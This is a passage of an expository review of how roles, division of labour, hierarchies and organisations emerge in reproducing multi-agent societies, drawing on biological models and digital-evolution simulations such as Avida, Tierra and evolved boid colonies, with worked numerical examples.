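A role can pass the test without being emergent. Ward and Henderson-Sellers (2009), in *Utilizing Dynamic Roles for Agents*, propose a "role library" where agents, including those that join later, can find out which roles the community accepts. Newcomers that follow the library would fill every vacancy correctly because a designer had described the job. To show that nobody designed the role, a researcher must also check the prompts and files that newcomers receive.

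### Reading roles into noise

*Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015) contrasts designs that specify an organisation with designs that specify only the agents' local behaviour. In the second kind, an organisation is only a pattern that an observer finds in the agents' interactions, so a careless observer can also find one that isn't there. Gordon thinks something like this happened in the study of ants. Biologists assumed that an ant's body size suited it to a particular task, although workers differ in size in only about 50 of 326 genera, and the evidence was weak even for those. Biologists then extended the word "caste" to ants that look alike and move from task to task.

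A language model used to label behaviour, such as the "AI Anthropologist" in *TerraLingua*, could make this mistake quickly. If a researcher gives it the logs of twelve agents and asks for the role of each, it will probably assign a role to all twelve, because the question implies that each agent has one. It may also copy the word "coordinator" from an agent's title without checking whether anyone followed that agent's instructions.

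Chance can also produce high scores on numerical measures of roles. Suppose twelve agents choose among five tasks at random and a researcher records ten acts by each. The mutual information averages about 0.31 bits, more than the 0.28 bits of the genuine 80/20 split, because small samples tend to look uneven. With a hundred independent acts per agent, it falls to about 0.03. If one fish digs once and another bites a predator's container once, the normalised score is a perfect 1. Ramesh and Taborsky found scores from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in groups of similar composition, with little consistency between repeats, and they name chance as one possible reason.

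Researchers can check a specialisation score by comparing it with what chance alone would give. They keep each agent's number of acts and each task's total, shuffle which agent did which act, and recalculate the score, perhaps a thousand times. The observed score is evidence of specialisation only if few of the shuffled scores reach it. Adjusted mutual information, which *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) discusses, makes a similar comparison by subtracting the average score of random groupings.

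*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* does something comparable for agents that start a task once the need for it is great enough. It takes the average probability *q* that an agent repeats its previous task, and calculates

*D* = *q* / (*p*₁² + *p*₂²) − 1,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two tasks' shares of all acts. Random choice gives 0. With equally common tasks, agents that repeat their task 80 per cent of the time score 0.6 and full specialists score 1. Two agents that swap tasks once a day, after hundreds of acts, would also score nearly 1, so a high *D* shows persistence from one act to the next and not necessarily a lasting specialist.

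Shuffling can mislead if acts come in bursts. Ramesh and Taborsky grouped repetitions of a task no more than ten seconds apart into a single bout, because their fish often repeated a task in quick succession. If each agent's hundred acts are ten random bouts of ten, the expected score from noise is back at 0.31 bits. Shuffling single acts would make that score look like strong evidence of specialisation, so a researcher should shuffle whole bouts.

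The same comparison works for a language-model labeller. The researcher removes names and titles from the logs, shuffles bouts between agents in half of them, and has the model label the agents in every log without indicating which logs were shuffled. The available labels must include "no role". If the model labels as many agents as coordinators in the shuffled logs as in the real ones, its labels are not evidence that the society has coordinators.

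## How reproduction can produce a division of labour

Suppose that some agents in a reproducing society write code while others test it, and that comparison with shuffled logs rules out chance as the explanation. Births and deaths could have produced this division of labour only if dividing the work increased some agents' number of successors and agents that began alike had some way to become different. Researchers have studied both conditions in simulations, mostly with agents far simpler than a language model.

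### When specialising pays

In a two-agent model, each agent has one unit of effort to divide between coding and testing. An effort of *x* on a task yields *x*ᵏ. The joint output is the agents' total yield on coding multiplied by their total yield on testing, because neither code nor tests are worth anything here without the other.

If each agent specialises, both totals are 1, so the output is 1 for any value of *k*. If each agent splits its effort evenly, the output is (2 × 0.5ᵏ)². When *k* is above 1, returns accelerate, meaning that the second half-unit of effort adds more than the first, perhaps because the agent improves with practice. At *k* = 1.5, generalists produce 0.5, half as much as specialists. When *k* is below 1, returns diminish, as they would if the first few tests caught most of the bugs. At *k* = 0.7, generalists produce about 1.52, more than specialists.

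In *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) derive three reasons for dividing labour. The most studied is accelerating returns. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that dividing the work made each workman more dexterous. Practice doesn't always have this effect. In one species of ant, the more specialised workers get no more done in a given time than the others.

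Comparing a pair of generalists with a pair of specialists also hides the difficulty of changing from one to the other. If *k* is 1.5 and one of two generalists switches entirely to coding while its partner keeps splitting its effort, the totals become 1.35 for coding and 0.35 for testing, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.48. Selection on the pair's output would remove this first specialist, even though two specialists would double the generalists' output. A small shift by one agent alone raises the output only if *k* is above 2, but equal and opposite shifts by both agents raise it whenever *k* is above 1.

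Two separate mutations are unlikely to produce such matching shifts. A single mutation could produce them if both agents run the same program and the change makes each respond to its location or to what the other is doing. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field, 2025) lists lack of coordination and mismatched productivity between partners among the obstacles that the first social bees and wasps would have faced.

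The output of the matched pair is also an example of synergy, where differentiated parts can achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions. *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor* (Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner, 2012) identifies synergy as a further factor favouring specialisation. According to Kramer and Kümmerli, Cooper and colleagues' model helps explain why groups divide tasks even when specialising makes individuals perform worse.

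### The cost of changing tasks

If switching tasks wastes time, an agent can also gain from specialising without getting any better at its task. A coding agent that switches to testing may have to load different files and read them again before it can do anything useful.

Goldsby tested the effect of such costs in Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993 as a platform for experiments on evolving programs. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that each "digital organism" in Avida is a program that reproduces by copying its own instructions one at a time. Researchers can reward a program for performing a calculation by giving it extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster.

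*The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) describes experiments in which groups of these programs competed. Nine logical operations each drew on a separate, limited resource. Each resource began at 100 units and gained one unit per time step, and a program that performed the matching operation took up to 5 per cent of the units available. Repeating one operation therefore brought in less and less, and a group did best if its members together performed all nine.

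When a group had gathered 500 units, it reproduced. The software emptied another group's space and placed a single organism there, with a copy of the successful group's genome, possibly with mutations. The successful group also went back to one organism. Because mutations happened only when a group reproduced, all the members of a group were clones.

Goldsby then made organisms lose 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles each time they changed task, and ran 50 populations at each setting for about 200,000 time steps. She also varied the number of units a group needed, and tried a different set of tasks in which organisms only had to adopt one of 25 numbered roles. The table gives the final mutual information between organisms and tasks. The values are not normalised, so a row with more tasks can reach higher scores.

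| Tasks, and units a group needs to reproduce | No cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine operations, 250 units | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Nine operations, 500 units | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Nine operations, 1,000 units | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 25 numbered roles, 1,000 units | 1.85 | 2.50 | 2.61 |

With 500 units, groups performed five or six kinds of operation whatever the penalty for switching. The penalty therefore changed how members divided the operations among themselves but had little effect on how many kinds the group performed.

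The 1,000-unit row for the nine operations is different because the environment starts with only 900 units. Groups had to wait for more to flow in, and they gained by harvesting every resource at once. This made dividing the work worthwhile even without a penalty for switching tasks, so adding a penalty made much less difference. Only the results under the highest penalty differed significantly from those with no penalty.

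Since the members were clones, they couldn't have inherited different jobs. To find out how the best groups had divided the work, Goldsby disabled some of their instructions. The median score for division of labour fell to zero in groups performing the nine operations when she disabled the instructions for sending and receiving messages. It also fell to zero in groups with numbered roles when she disabled the instructions for sensing location. In both cases, this was partly because many groups could no longer gather enough resources to reproduce in the time allowed.

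In one group, each organism added its column number to five times its row number and adopted the role with the resulting number, so an organism in column 3 of row 2 took role 13. This shared rule gives every clone a different job, which is the kind of coordinated shift that the pair of generalists needed. If the organism in role 13 dies, its replacement in that cell will also adopt role 13, whether or not the group needs it.

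Specialisation can also change what an agent can do alone. Goldsby describes a colony that performed seven kinds of task, although its members could perform only one when she isolated them. Some organisms had evolved to pass partial results to others, which used them to build more complex ones. Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) report the same experiments in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor* and conclude that switching costs may drive a loss of independence as well as a division of labour. Testing agents one at a time would badly underestimate what such a society can do, and a society that lost a few members could lose more abilities than those members had individually.

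Goldsby specified the tasks, rewarded groups for variety and made whole groups reproduce, but she did not specify which organism should do which task. The experiments are good evidence that selection can assign the tasks in this setup, but weaker evidence about societies where nobody rewards the group or where group members are not clones.

### From a difference in threshold to a specialist

The response threshold model supplies a rule by which agents can divide work without messages or a map. Every task gives off a stimulus *s*, such as the number of unrepaired bugs, and each agent has a threshold θ for that task. The probability that an agent takes up the task is

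*s*ⁿ / (*s*ⁿ + θⁿ),

where *n* sets how sharply the agent reacts as the stimulus passes its threshold. With *s* = 4 and *n* = 2, an agent whose threshold is 2 acts with probability 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. An agent whose threshold is 8 acts with probability 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2.

Agents that begin with the same threshold can still develop different thresholds through reinforcement, where doing a task lowers an agent's threshold for it and not doing it raises the threshold. If two agents start with a threshold of 4 and the stimulus is also 4, each acts with probability 0.5. If only the first happens to act, its threshold might drop to 3 while the other's rises to 5. The next time the stimulus is 4, the first acts with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.39. If the same thing happens again, the thresholds become 2 and 6, and the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.31.

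The first agent then widens the gap by fixing bugs, which lowers *s*. If *s* falls to 2, the first agent still acts half the time, but the second acts only one time in ten. If the first agent dies, bugs accumulate. Once *s* reaches 12, the second agent acts with probability 0.8 and its threshold begins to fall, so it becomes the new repairer without anyone noticing a vacancy or appointing a successor.

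Two agents that ran for ever and never reproduced could specialise through reinforcement, so finding specialists among reproducing agents doesn't establish that selection produced them.

Selection can act on thresholds when agents inherit them. A child might start with its parent's initial threshold, plus a small random change, and inherit nothing the parent learned. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* started with identical, unspecialised workers and let their thresholds evolve. When workers lost time by switching tasks, selection favoured thresholds on either side of the middle, and the population branched into two types. Branching could also occur when specialising had no direct benefit, if selection strongly favoured an unequal distribution of workers across the tasks.

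*Evolution of heritable behavioural differences* (Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring, 2015) explains how a division of labour can preserve the inherited differences it depends on, so that neither type takes over. Individuals are drawn at random into groups whose joint task has two subtasks, and the benefit is greatest near a particular ratio between them. For example, if the subtasks are coding and testing and coders are too common, groups that happen to contain an extra tester do better. Testers then leave more successors until they in turn become too common.

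Inherited thresholds determine which agents work and how large the backlog is, but the flow of bugs determines how many agents work. Suppose that six new bugs appear in each time step and each working agent repairs two. The number of bugs is steady only when three agents are working. If every threshold doubles, bugs build up until there are twice as many as before. Each agent's probability of working then returns to its earlier value, and three agents are again at work. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* calls this limited influence of thresholds an important drawback, because even strong selection for a different distribution of workers does not easily produce it.

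### A way of life that nobody assigned

Researchers chose the tasks in all these models, but the ecologist Thomas Ray set none in Tierra, a simulation he built around 1990, a few years before Avida. He filled a computer's memory with programs that competed for space and processor time and gained only by copying themselves. A separate routine removed old or faulty programs.

Ray's original program had 80 instructions, including a routine for copying. Mutation eventually produced a program of 45 instructions that lacked this routine. Tierra allowed programs to read and execute one another's code, so the shorter program could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine. Ray called such programs parasites. Having fewer instructions to copy gave parasites an advantage where they had hosts nearby, but they lost it when hosts became scarce because they could not reproduce alone.

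In response to the parasites, some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved ways to capture a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves. Nobody had designed these strategies, although Ray had made them possible by letting programs execute one another's code.

Parasites and hosts consistently did different things, so they had a division of labour in a minimal sense, but the hosts got nothing in return for the use of their copying routines. In the software example, an agent that collected its budget by presenting other agents' finished work would resemble the parasites. It could leave many successors and appear in the logs as a distinct specialist while adding nothing to the product.

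### When the agent that does the work pays for it

Parasites prosper by avoiding a burden. Agents that take on a burdensome task may leave fewer successors, so a division of labour can fail even when it benefits the whole group. This is the main objection to explaining useful specialists by selection.

Suppose that testing leaves the tester with one fewer successor but adds five successors, shared equally among the ten agents in its group. Each agent's share is 0.5, so the tester loses 0.5 overall while each of the other nine gains 0.5. The group gains a net four successors, but a disposition to test would die out if groups formed at random.

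Relatedness changes the result. In this context it measures how much likelier an agent's groupmates are to carry its inherited disposition than the population at large, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. The disposition spreads if the tester's own share, plus relatedness times the others' shares, exceeds the cost:

0.5 + 4.5*r* > 1,

which holds when *r* is above one-ninth. This is a version of the rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Among clones it holds easily, which is one reason why the Avida colonies could evolve members that served the group.

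Digital organisms built from clonal cells can evolve cells that give up reproduction. *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?* discusses experiments by Goldsby and other researchers in which useful work damaged a cell's genome. When the damage was slight, every cell did some work and some reproduction. When it was moderate, cells that could not propagate themselves did most of the work, while other cells did little work and reproduced. When it was extreme, the cells became less differentiated again, probably because the work was too damaging for any arrangement to support. In the two-celled organisms modelled in *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms*, one cell type likewise evolved to monopolise reproduction, while the other put more of its resources into foraging. In the most extreme case, where the organism could regenerate a dead cell, the second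 type put all its resources into foraging and repaired none of its own damage.

A drawback of high relatedness is that close relatives differ little in what they inherit. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* therefore examines how consistent differences can arise among close kin. Clones need a rule that makes them behave differently in different circumstances, such as the rule that turned rows and columns into roles.

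Age can determine which task an organism performs. Goldsby required clonal groups to perform each of two operations 250 times before they could reproduce, and gave one of the operations a 25 per cent chance of killing the organism that attempted it. Even when the ancestral program attempted the deadly operation first, its descendants evolved to perform the safe one at a mean age of 453 cycles and the deadly one at 750. They typically performed the safe operation, copied themselves and then attempted the deadly one. A worker that dies after copying itself is a smaller loss to its group than one that dies before. When both operations were equally deadly, the order followed the ancestor's program.

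In small groups, sharing output can be enough to favour testing even when the agents are unrelated. In a group of four, the five extra successors come to 1.25 each, so a tester that gives up one successor to test still gains 0.25 overall. Testing therefore spreads if all offspring compete across the whole population. If they compete only for places in their own group, testers lose because their groupmates gain more than they do. Such local competition also weakens the argument from relatedness, because a tester's help to one relative may just displace another.

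Selection between groups is the remaining way to produce a division of labour. Goldsby ran groups of genetically different organisms that could perform five operations with unequal rewards, so each organism gained by choosing the operation with the highest reward. Without selection between groups, the groups evolved to perform fewer than three of the five operations. With selection both within and between groups, they performed four on average and five at best. When a group succeeded, the software copied all its members exactly into another group's space. This design makes selection between groups unusually effective, because a group that reproduces by sending out a few random founders would often lose part of its mix of members.

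Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) studied the same conflict further in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Depending on the settings, a group could evolve to contain one lineage or several. In groups with several, lineages in highly rewarded roles limited their own reproduction, which kept them from crowding out the lineages that performed the other roles.

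Division of labour may not require selecting individuals separately. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* selected simulated robot teams only by how many items each team retrieved, without specifying how to split up the job. The robots came to specialise in different subtasks. Robots within a team did not compete for offspring, so doing the less rewarding part of the job put a robot at no reproductive disadvantage.

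Selection between groups fails when groups rarely replace one another. If agents that refuse to test had the same advantage over their groupmates as the better lineage in the earlier example, they could grow from 1 per cent of a group to half in about 56 generations. Groups with enough testers would need to displace other groups well before then. In the software example, a user selects between groups by keeping or discarding whole teams based on the finished product. A scheduler that bases each agent's budget for copies on that agent's visible output selects within groups, and it may eliminate the testers that the user wants.

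Such obstacles may be common. In *The evolutionary history of division of labour*, Simpson (2012) notes that many colonial and social animals have no division of labour after as much as 500 million years of evolution. He argues that the usual explanations cannot account for these cases because they imply that functional differences evolve easily. He looks instead to selection at more than one level.

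### Selecting agents and groups together

In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) model agents that are born, reproduce and die within groups while an outer process selects among the groups. They wanted to know whether different ways of getting resources could keep reappearing as the agents were replaced.

The agents are discs, called boids after an early simulation of flocking, that move around a plane and can pass through one another. Each carries a store of resource. A boid "grazes" whenever it moves less than the group's average, and gains 0.1 times the difference. When two boids overlap, resource also flows from the one with more to the one with less, at 0.2 times the difference between their stores. If one has 30 units and the other 10, four units flow to the second in one step. Grazing adds resource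 to the group, while exchange only redistributes it. Boids lose resource by accelerating and turning, and every store also leaks a little.

The two channels favour different behaviour. A boid must slow down to graze, but it is more likely to meet others if it moves. If one boid's movement is 10 and another's is 2, the average is 6 and the slower one gains 0.4. If both move the same amount, neither gains anything. A group would therefore starve if every boid tried to graze by slowing to the same speed. The boids that move more raise the average for the grazers, and can take back some of the grazers' gains by bumping into them.

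A boid reproduces when it has kept at least 20 units in store for 40 steps, and it gives half of its store to its child. Any boid that meets this requirement may reproduce, without being ranked against the others, which is known as minimal-criteria selection. A boid that stays below 2 units for 40 steps dies, and the chance of dying of old age rises from zero at 400 steps to certainty at 600. Five founders in each group cannot die, so that a bad start doesn't end the run.

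A small neural network with 40 internal units controls each boid. Its inputs include the distance and resource level of nearby boids, along with the boid's own movement and recent gains and losses. The network has two parts, which are inherited differently. Each boid has its own connections among the 40 internal units, which it passes to its children with mutations. The rest of the network, including the connections from the inputs and to the outputs, is identical in every member of the group. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this part the shared controller substrate.

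The mutations are only partly random. A second, smaller network, which the group also shares, calculates a change to each connection from the connection's present strength, how active the units at its two ends have been, and how the parent has recently been gaining and losing resource. Random noise then adjusts this change. The parent's experience can thus influence how its child differs from it, which makes the process closer to Lamarckian inheritance than to copying with random variation.

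Selection between groups acts on the shared controller and on this mutation operator. In each of 2,000 generations, an optimisation algorithm tried 50 groups from two starting positions and ran each for 4,000 steps. It favoured the groups that gained the most from grazing after losses to movement and leakage, gave a small bonus for keeping boids alive longer, and did not count exchange.

Both parts of the groups' fitness rose over the generations and then levelled off. To look for roles, Chaturvedi and colleagues then ran the optimised model with room for 250 boids. The run lasted 30,000 steps, or at least 50 successive lifetimes, since no boid except the founders could live past 600 steps. They labelled a boid a grazer or an exchanger if its recent income from that activity exceeded both its income from the other and its costs, and "suboptimal" otherwise. Boids changed roles during their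 lives, so the roles were not castes, but the share of boids in each role stayed roughly stable in the mature colony. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare this to the flexible task allocation that Gordon describes in ants.

The researchers removed parts of the model to find out what had produced these results. Replacing the evolved mutation operator with random noise lowered the group's net intake slightly until the colony matured. When they also replaced the shared controller with a random one, net intake and exchange stayed near zero, so most of the performance came from the shared controller. The shared controller also partly explains why the objection about costly tasks has little force here. No boid can gain by having a different controller from its neighbours, because they all have the same one, and a well-fed boid that touches a hungry one cannot refuse to share.

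None of these comparisons removed inheritance between individual boids. Giving every newborn fresh random connections among its internal units would test whether selection among individuals contributes to the roles, or whether a good shared controller produces them from almost any starting point. The objective also contributes to the roles. Total grazing depends on how unequally the boids move, so selection for grazing income directly favours groups whose members behave differently.

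More surprisingly, exchange increased over the generations even though the group-level objective did not include it. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that exchange indirectly helps to sustain the colony. This is plausible because exchange can keep a fast-moving boid alive long enough to raise the average for the grazers. But they measure exchange by dividing the total by all 50 places in a group, including the empty ones, so if evolved groups contain more living boids, the figure will rise even if each boid exchanges no more than before. Dividing by the number of living boids would remove this effect, and switching exchange off in an evolved colony would show whether the colony needs it.

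## How leaders and lasting organisations form

An organisation is a structure of linked roles that coordinates action and can outlast its members. The grazers and exchangers in Chaturvedi and colleagues' colonies divide their labour, but none directs the others, and nothing in the colony resembles a firm or a government. Similarly, a coder and a tester can divide their labour without ever exchanging a result. They form an organisation only if the tester's reports determine what the coder does next and newcomers can replace either of them without ending the arrangement.

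### Three tests of an organisation

A market in which strangers trade processor time nearly meets the definition of an organisation. Buyer and seller are linked roles, because neither can exist without the other, and trading continues as old traders die and new ones arrive. Prices influence what everyone does, but one trader's work doesn't oblige another to do a particular task, so the coordination is loose. The body that runs the market may be a clearer case. It is an organisation if one agent matches bids, another settles disputes and successors take over from both.

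A lineage outlasts its members by definition. The lineages in Lo and Zhao's model continue for many generations, but their members share only a disposition. They have no roles and do nothing together. A lineage would become an organisation if, for example, its oldest member assigned work to the others and the next oldest took over when that member died.

In a tree of spawned helpers, the parent and its helpers have linked roles and coordinate closely. The tree dissolves when the job ends, but it still counts as a small organisation if another agent can take over when the parent is lost. A researcher could test this by stopping the parent halfway through a job and checking whether a new agent picks up the parent's notes and the helpers report to that agent.

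A cluster of agents can outlast its members without being an organisation. Gilbert (2002), in *Varieties of emergence*, ran Schelling's segregation model with 1,500 agents and replaced a random 5 per cent of them at every step with agents of random colour. After about 20 steps most of the original agents had gone, but the single-colour clusters remained. These clusters are not organisations because their members have no roles.

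### A hierarchy of speakers

A hierarchy is a structure in which influence runs mostly in one direction, from some agents to others. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, looked for the minimal conditions under which one forms in a population with no appointed leaders. Their agents move around a space that contains food and five villages. An agent that is short of energy forages with two idle agents nearby, while an agent with energy to spare goes to a village and waits for a mate. The risk of death rises once an agent reaches the age of ten or runs out of energy. With *N* agents and room for *K*, the birth rate is

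*f*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *f* is fertility. A population at half its capacity therefore reproduces at half the maximum rate, and a population at 90 per cent of capacity at a tenth of it.

Each agent has a capability, α, which also serves as its social standing and stays fixed for life. The founders' capabilities average 100. A child receives 0.9 times the stronger parent's capability plus 0.1 times the parents' average, so parents at 100 and 110 have a child at 109.5. Some children then mutate, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of *u*, the mutation amplitude. Agents with higher relative standing tend to have more offspring.

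When three agents forage together, one becomes the speaker and the other two listen. A softmax rule chooses the speaker. In its general form, agent *i* speaks with probability

exp(βα*ᵢ*) / Σ exp(βα*ⱼ*),

where the sum runs over the three agents and β determines how much a difference in capability matters. If β is 0.1, an agent at 105 in a group with two agents at 100 speaks about 45 per cent of the time. Under a rule that made the chance proportional to capability, it would speak 34 per cent of the time, barely more than an equal turn. The formula that Mao and Tino give has no β, which amounts to setting it at 1. The agent at 105 would then speak almost 99 per cent of the time.

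The three agents divide the food so that agent *i* receives a share of

(1 + *d*α*ᵢ*) / Σ(1 + *d*α*ⱼ*).

The coefficient *d* is meant to represent the listeners' support or resistance. It is above 1 when the speaker is stronger than its listeners and below 1 when it is weaker. But when capabilities are near 100, *d* has almost no effect. The agent with a capability of 105 receives 34.4 per cent of the food whether *d* is 1 or 5.

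To measure hierarchy, Mao and Tino count how often each agent has listened to each other agent. They then give every agent a level, *h*, chosen to put speakers as nearly as possible one level above their listeners. Trophic incoherence, a measure that ecologists developed for food webs, is the average squared error that remains:

*F* = Σ *wᵢⱼ*(*hⱼ* − *hᵢ* − 1)² / Σ *wᵢⱼ*,

where *wᵢⱼ* is the number of times *i* has listened to *j*. If B always listens to A, their levels can differ by exactly 1, and *F* is 0. If they listen to each other equally often, the best levels are equal, every link misses by 1, and *F* is 1. If B listens nine times for every time A does, the best gap is 0.8 and *F* is 0.36. A low score therefore means a strong hierarchy.

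Mao and Tino ran each combination of settings 20 times for 30,000 steps. With a mutation amplitude of 0.1 or less, incoherence stayed above 0.9 however much the founders differed. With an amplitude of 1 or 2, it fell to a low level and varied little between runs. Runs varied most at about 0.5, where some became ordered and others did not. Lasting hierarchy thus depended much more on mutation than on the founders' initial differences, which mainly affected how early order appeared.

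The inheritance rule probably explains much of this. Differences shrink from one generation to the next because a child's capability is so close to that of its stronger parent. If founders mate at random and have equal numbers of children, the spread in capability is about a fifth smaller among the children than among the founders. Mutation keeps adding new differences, but the founders' original differences have almost no chance of lasting 30,000 steps.

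### How much of the hierarchy was built in

In Mao and Tino's model, a more capable agent speaks more often, eats slightly more and has more offspring, which inherit its capability. High capability has no drawbacks, and listeners can't refuse a speaker. A hierarchy is therefore the expected result once agents differ enough in capability.

The speaker rule alone may determine how much mutation a hierarchy needs. For a pair of agents that often forage together, the formula without β gives an incoherence of 0.998 if their capabilities differ by 0.1, 0.79 if they differ by 1 and 0.42 if they differ by 2. Mao and Tino count a hierarchy as stable if the median incoherence is below 0.45 and the runs agree closely. They therefore found hierarchies at roughly the mutation amplitudes that would create large enough gaps. With β at 0.1, the gaps would have to be ten times as large for the same effect,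 so the critical amplitude is a poor guide to societies that choose speakers in another way.

A fixed population of immortal agents with the same gaps would also have low incoherence. Suppose 30 agents are strictly ranked by ability, every pair forages together equally often, and the stronger agent always speaks. Their incoherence is 0.31, the same as in Mao and Tino's example of an ordered network. Low incoherence can therefore reflect a ranking by ability, without any process that turns small advantages into large ones. Speaking often does not make an agent more capable in this model, so such a process could work only through reproduction.

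Researchers could test whether births maintain the hierarchy through inheritance and selection or only by replacing agents. They could give each newborn a capability drawn at random from the current population and make an agent's number of offspring independent of its standing. If incoherence stayed low, replacing agents would be enough to maintain the hierarchy.

The result is also only a weak case of organisation. Speaker and listener are linked roles, and the ranking persists as agents die. But the rule picks a new speaker for every foraging trip, and the speaker does not affect how much food the three agents find, so it has little to coordinate.

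### What followers gain from a leader

Agents that can refuse to follow a leader need a reason to follow one. Powers and Lehmann (2014) give such a reason in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, using a simulation of human groups when farming began. Each individual inherits a preference for or against having a leader. In each group, a random individual among those who want a leader becomes the leader, the others who want one follow, and the rest do without. Those with a leader and those without both try to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system.

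In Powers and Lehmann's model, larger groups find it harder to organise. A group of *n* individuals succeeds with probability exp(−γ*n*), where γ is smaller if the group has a leader. In one setting, γ is 0.01 with a leader and 0.1 without. A group of twenty then succeeds 82 per cent of the time with a leader and 14 per cent without. A group of eighty succeeds 45 per cent of the time with a leader and almost never without one.

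A leader can therefore keep much of the surplus and still leave its followers better off. At a group size of 20, followers receive more on average than leaderless individuals as long as the leader keeps less than about 83 per cent. If γ without a leader is only 0.02, the limit falls to about 18 per cent. In the simulations, the preference for leaders spread in the first setting but not in the second.

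Growth then makes the change hard to reverse. A surplus lets a group support more members, and a larger group with a leader can still produce a surplus, so it grows further. Its members eventually crowd out leaderless individuals in the same place. By then, an individual may have no realistic chance of living without a leader, although nobody has forced it to follow one. In Powers and Lehmann's model, hierarchy became stable when the surplus greatly raised the number of individuals a place could support, but it appeared only temporarily when the increase was small.

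Powers and Lehmann assume that leaders help large groups to organise. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, derive this benefit from the way individuals persuade one another. Each individual has an influence between 0 and 1 and starts with an opinion on the same scale. At each step one individual speaks to 30 others, and discussion continues until opinions nearly agree. A leader with an influence of 0.75 is 81 times as likely to speak as a follower with 0.25. Hearing an opinion of 0.8 moves such a follower's opinion from 0.2 to 0.5 if the speaker is the leader, but only to 0.206 if the speaker is another follower.

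Groups without leaders take much longer to agree as they grow, while groups with a few leaders slow down less. Time spent on discussion reduces what the group produces. When agents inherited their level of influence with mutation, populations evolved a minority of influential individuals and a majority of easily persuaded ones, and groups grew from 50 members to several hundred. Hierarchy made it workable for groups to grow, and they gained more from it as they did. *Playing the political game* reports a similar process in which the growing burden is negotiating the group's rules.

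Perret and colleagues assume that leaders have no better information than anyone else and that what the group decides does not affect how much it produces. Leaders in this model therefore help only by speeding up decisions. In the software example, a coordinator that quickly persuaded fifty agents to use the wrong database would count as a success. The benefit is plausible where any shared plan is better than a long argument, but it may disappear where a bad decision does more harm than a slow one.

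*Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* suggests that conflict also contributes to hierarchy in large groups. In its model, larger groups contain more individuals that fight over resources. A link between group size and hierarchy therefore does not show that followers benefit.

### Too many leaders, and one who takes too much

The food-sharing rule in Mao and Tino's model has the same form as one that Perret and colleagues used. In the earlier version, influence lies between 0 and 1, so the coefficient *d* strongly affects how much food each individual receives. An individual whose opinion fully prevails receives twice as much as one with no influence when *d* is 1, and six times as much when *d* is 5. Perret and colleagues found that hierarchy evolved when *d* was low but not when it was high, because large rewards for influence led too many individuals to become leaders and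 groups lost the advantage of having few leaders.

In *Being a leader or being the leader* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2019), groups choose by majority between an informal hierarchy, in which everyone with a dominant personality acts as a leader, and an institution that appoints one of them as the only leader. If a group has the institution, every member contributes to its upkeep. Two informal leaders can be little better than none, because followers swing back and forth between them. Appointing a single leader avoids this problem and limits the extra reward for leading to one individual, however many want the position.

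Preferences for the institution spread despite its cost, particularly where rewards were unequal or decisions urgent. On average, only slightly more than half of each group's members came to prefer it, because a larger majority had no additional effect. The institution is closer to an organisation than an informal hierarchy is, because the leader's position exists independently of whoever holds it and each generation fills it again. But Perret and colleagues programmed the institution to have exactly one leader, so the model explains why groups would adopt it but not how anyone would invent it.

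In both of these models, the researchers fix *d* for each run, so leaders cannot change how unequal the rewards are. Powers and Lehmann instead let the leader's share of the surplus evolve, and use that share to measure despotism. A leader that keeps more has more offspring, which makes one of them more likely to become the next leader. But followers' offspring may leave if the leader takes more than they will tolerate, and a smaller group produces less surplus.

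In Powers and Lehmann's model, leadership turns into despotism when leaving a group becomes riskier. If followers can move freely, those that tolerate little inequality do well, and leaders evolve to share most of the surplus. If one in five of those who move die, followers evolve to tolerate more inequality and leaders evolve to take more. Powers and Lehmann cite Peru as a historical parallel. Early states formed there among farmers in narrow valleys, but less readily in the Amazon basin, where people could find other land. Despotism also increases with the number of extra offspring a leader can gain from the surplus, which Powers and Lehmann use to represent followers' inability to resist.

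Their historical account starts from egalitarian groups, and *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* describes challenges to that starting point, including signs of early inequality on the Pacific Northwest coast. The argument about leaving doesn't depend on this history. A software agent that can take its notes and budget to another coordinator is like a follower who can move freely. If the coordinator holds the only copy of the notes, an agent that leaves has to start again, which gives the coordinator the kind of power over it that dependence networks describe.

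### Organisations that agents found

In the models of informal hierarchy, leaders arise without anyone deciding to have them. Some organisations are instead created deliberately, as when a town's inhabitants notice frequent fires, agree that something must be done and pay for a fire service. *Agent-Based Evolving Societies* (Vanhée, Ferber and Dignum, 2013) uses this example to introduce a method for building artificial societies that add organisations to themselves.

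An organisation in their method has a purpose, a cost and an effect. The method has five steps:

1. Individual agents record how often they meet a problem, such as fires.
2. The society combines these records into a collective measure, perhaps by a vote or an average.
3. If the measure is high enough and the society can afford the cost, it creates the organisation.
4. Agents in the organisation do work that should reduce the problem, such as putting out fires.
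5. The society disbands the organisation if the problem goes away or the money runs out.

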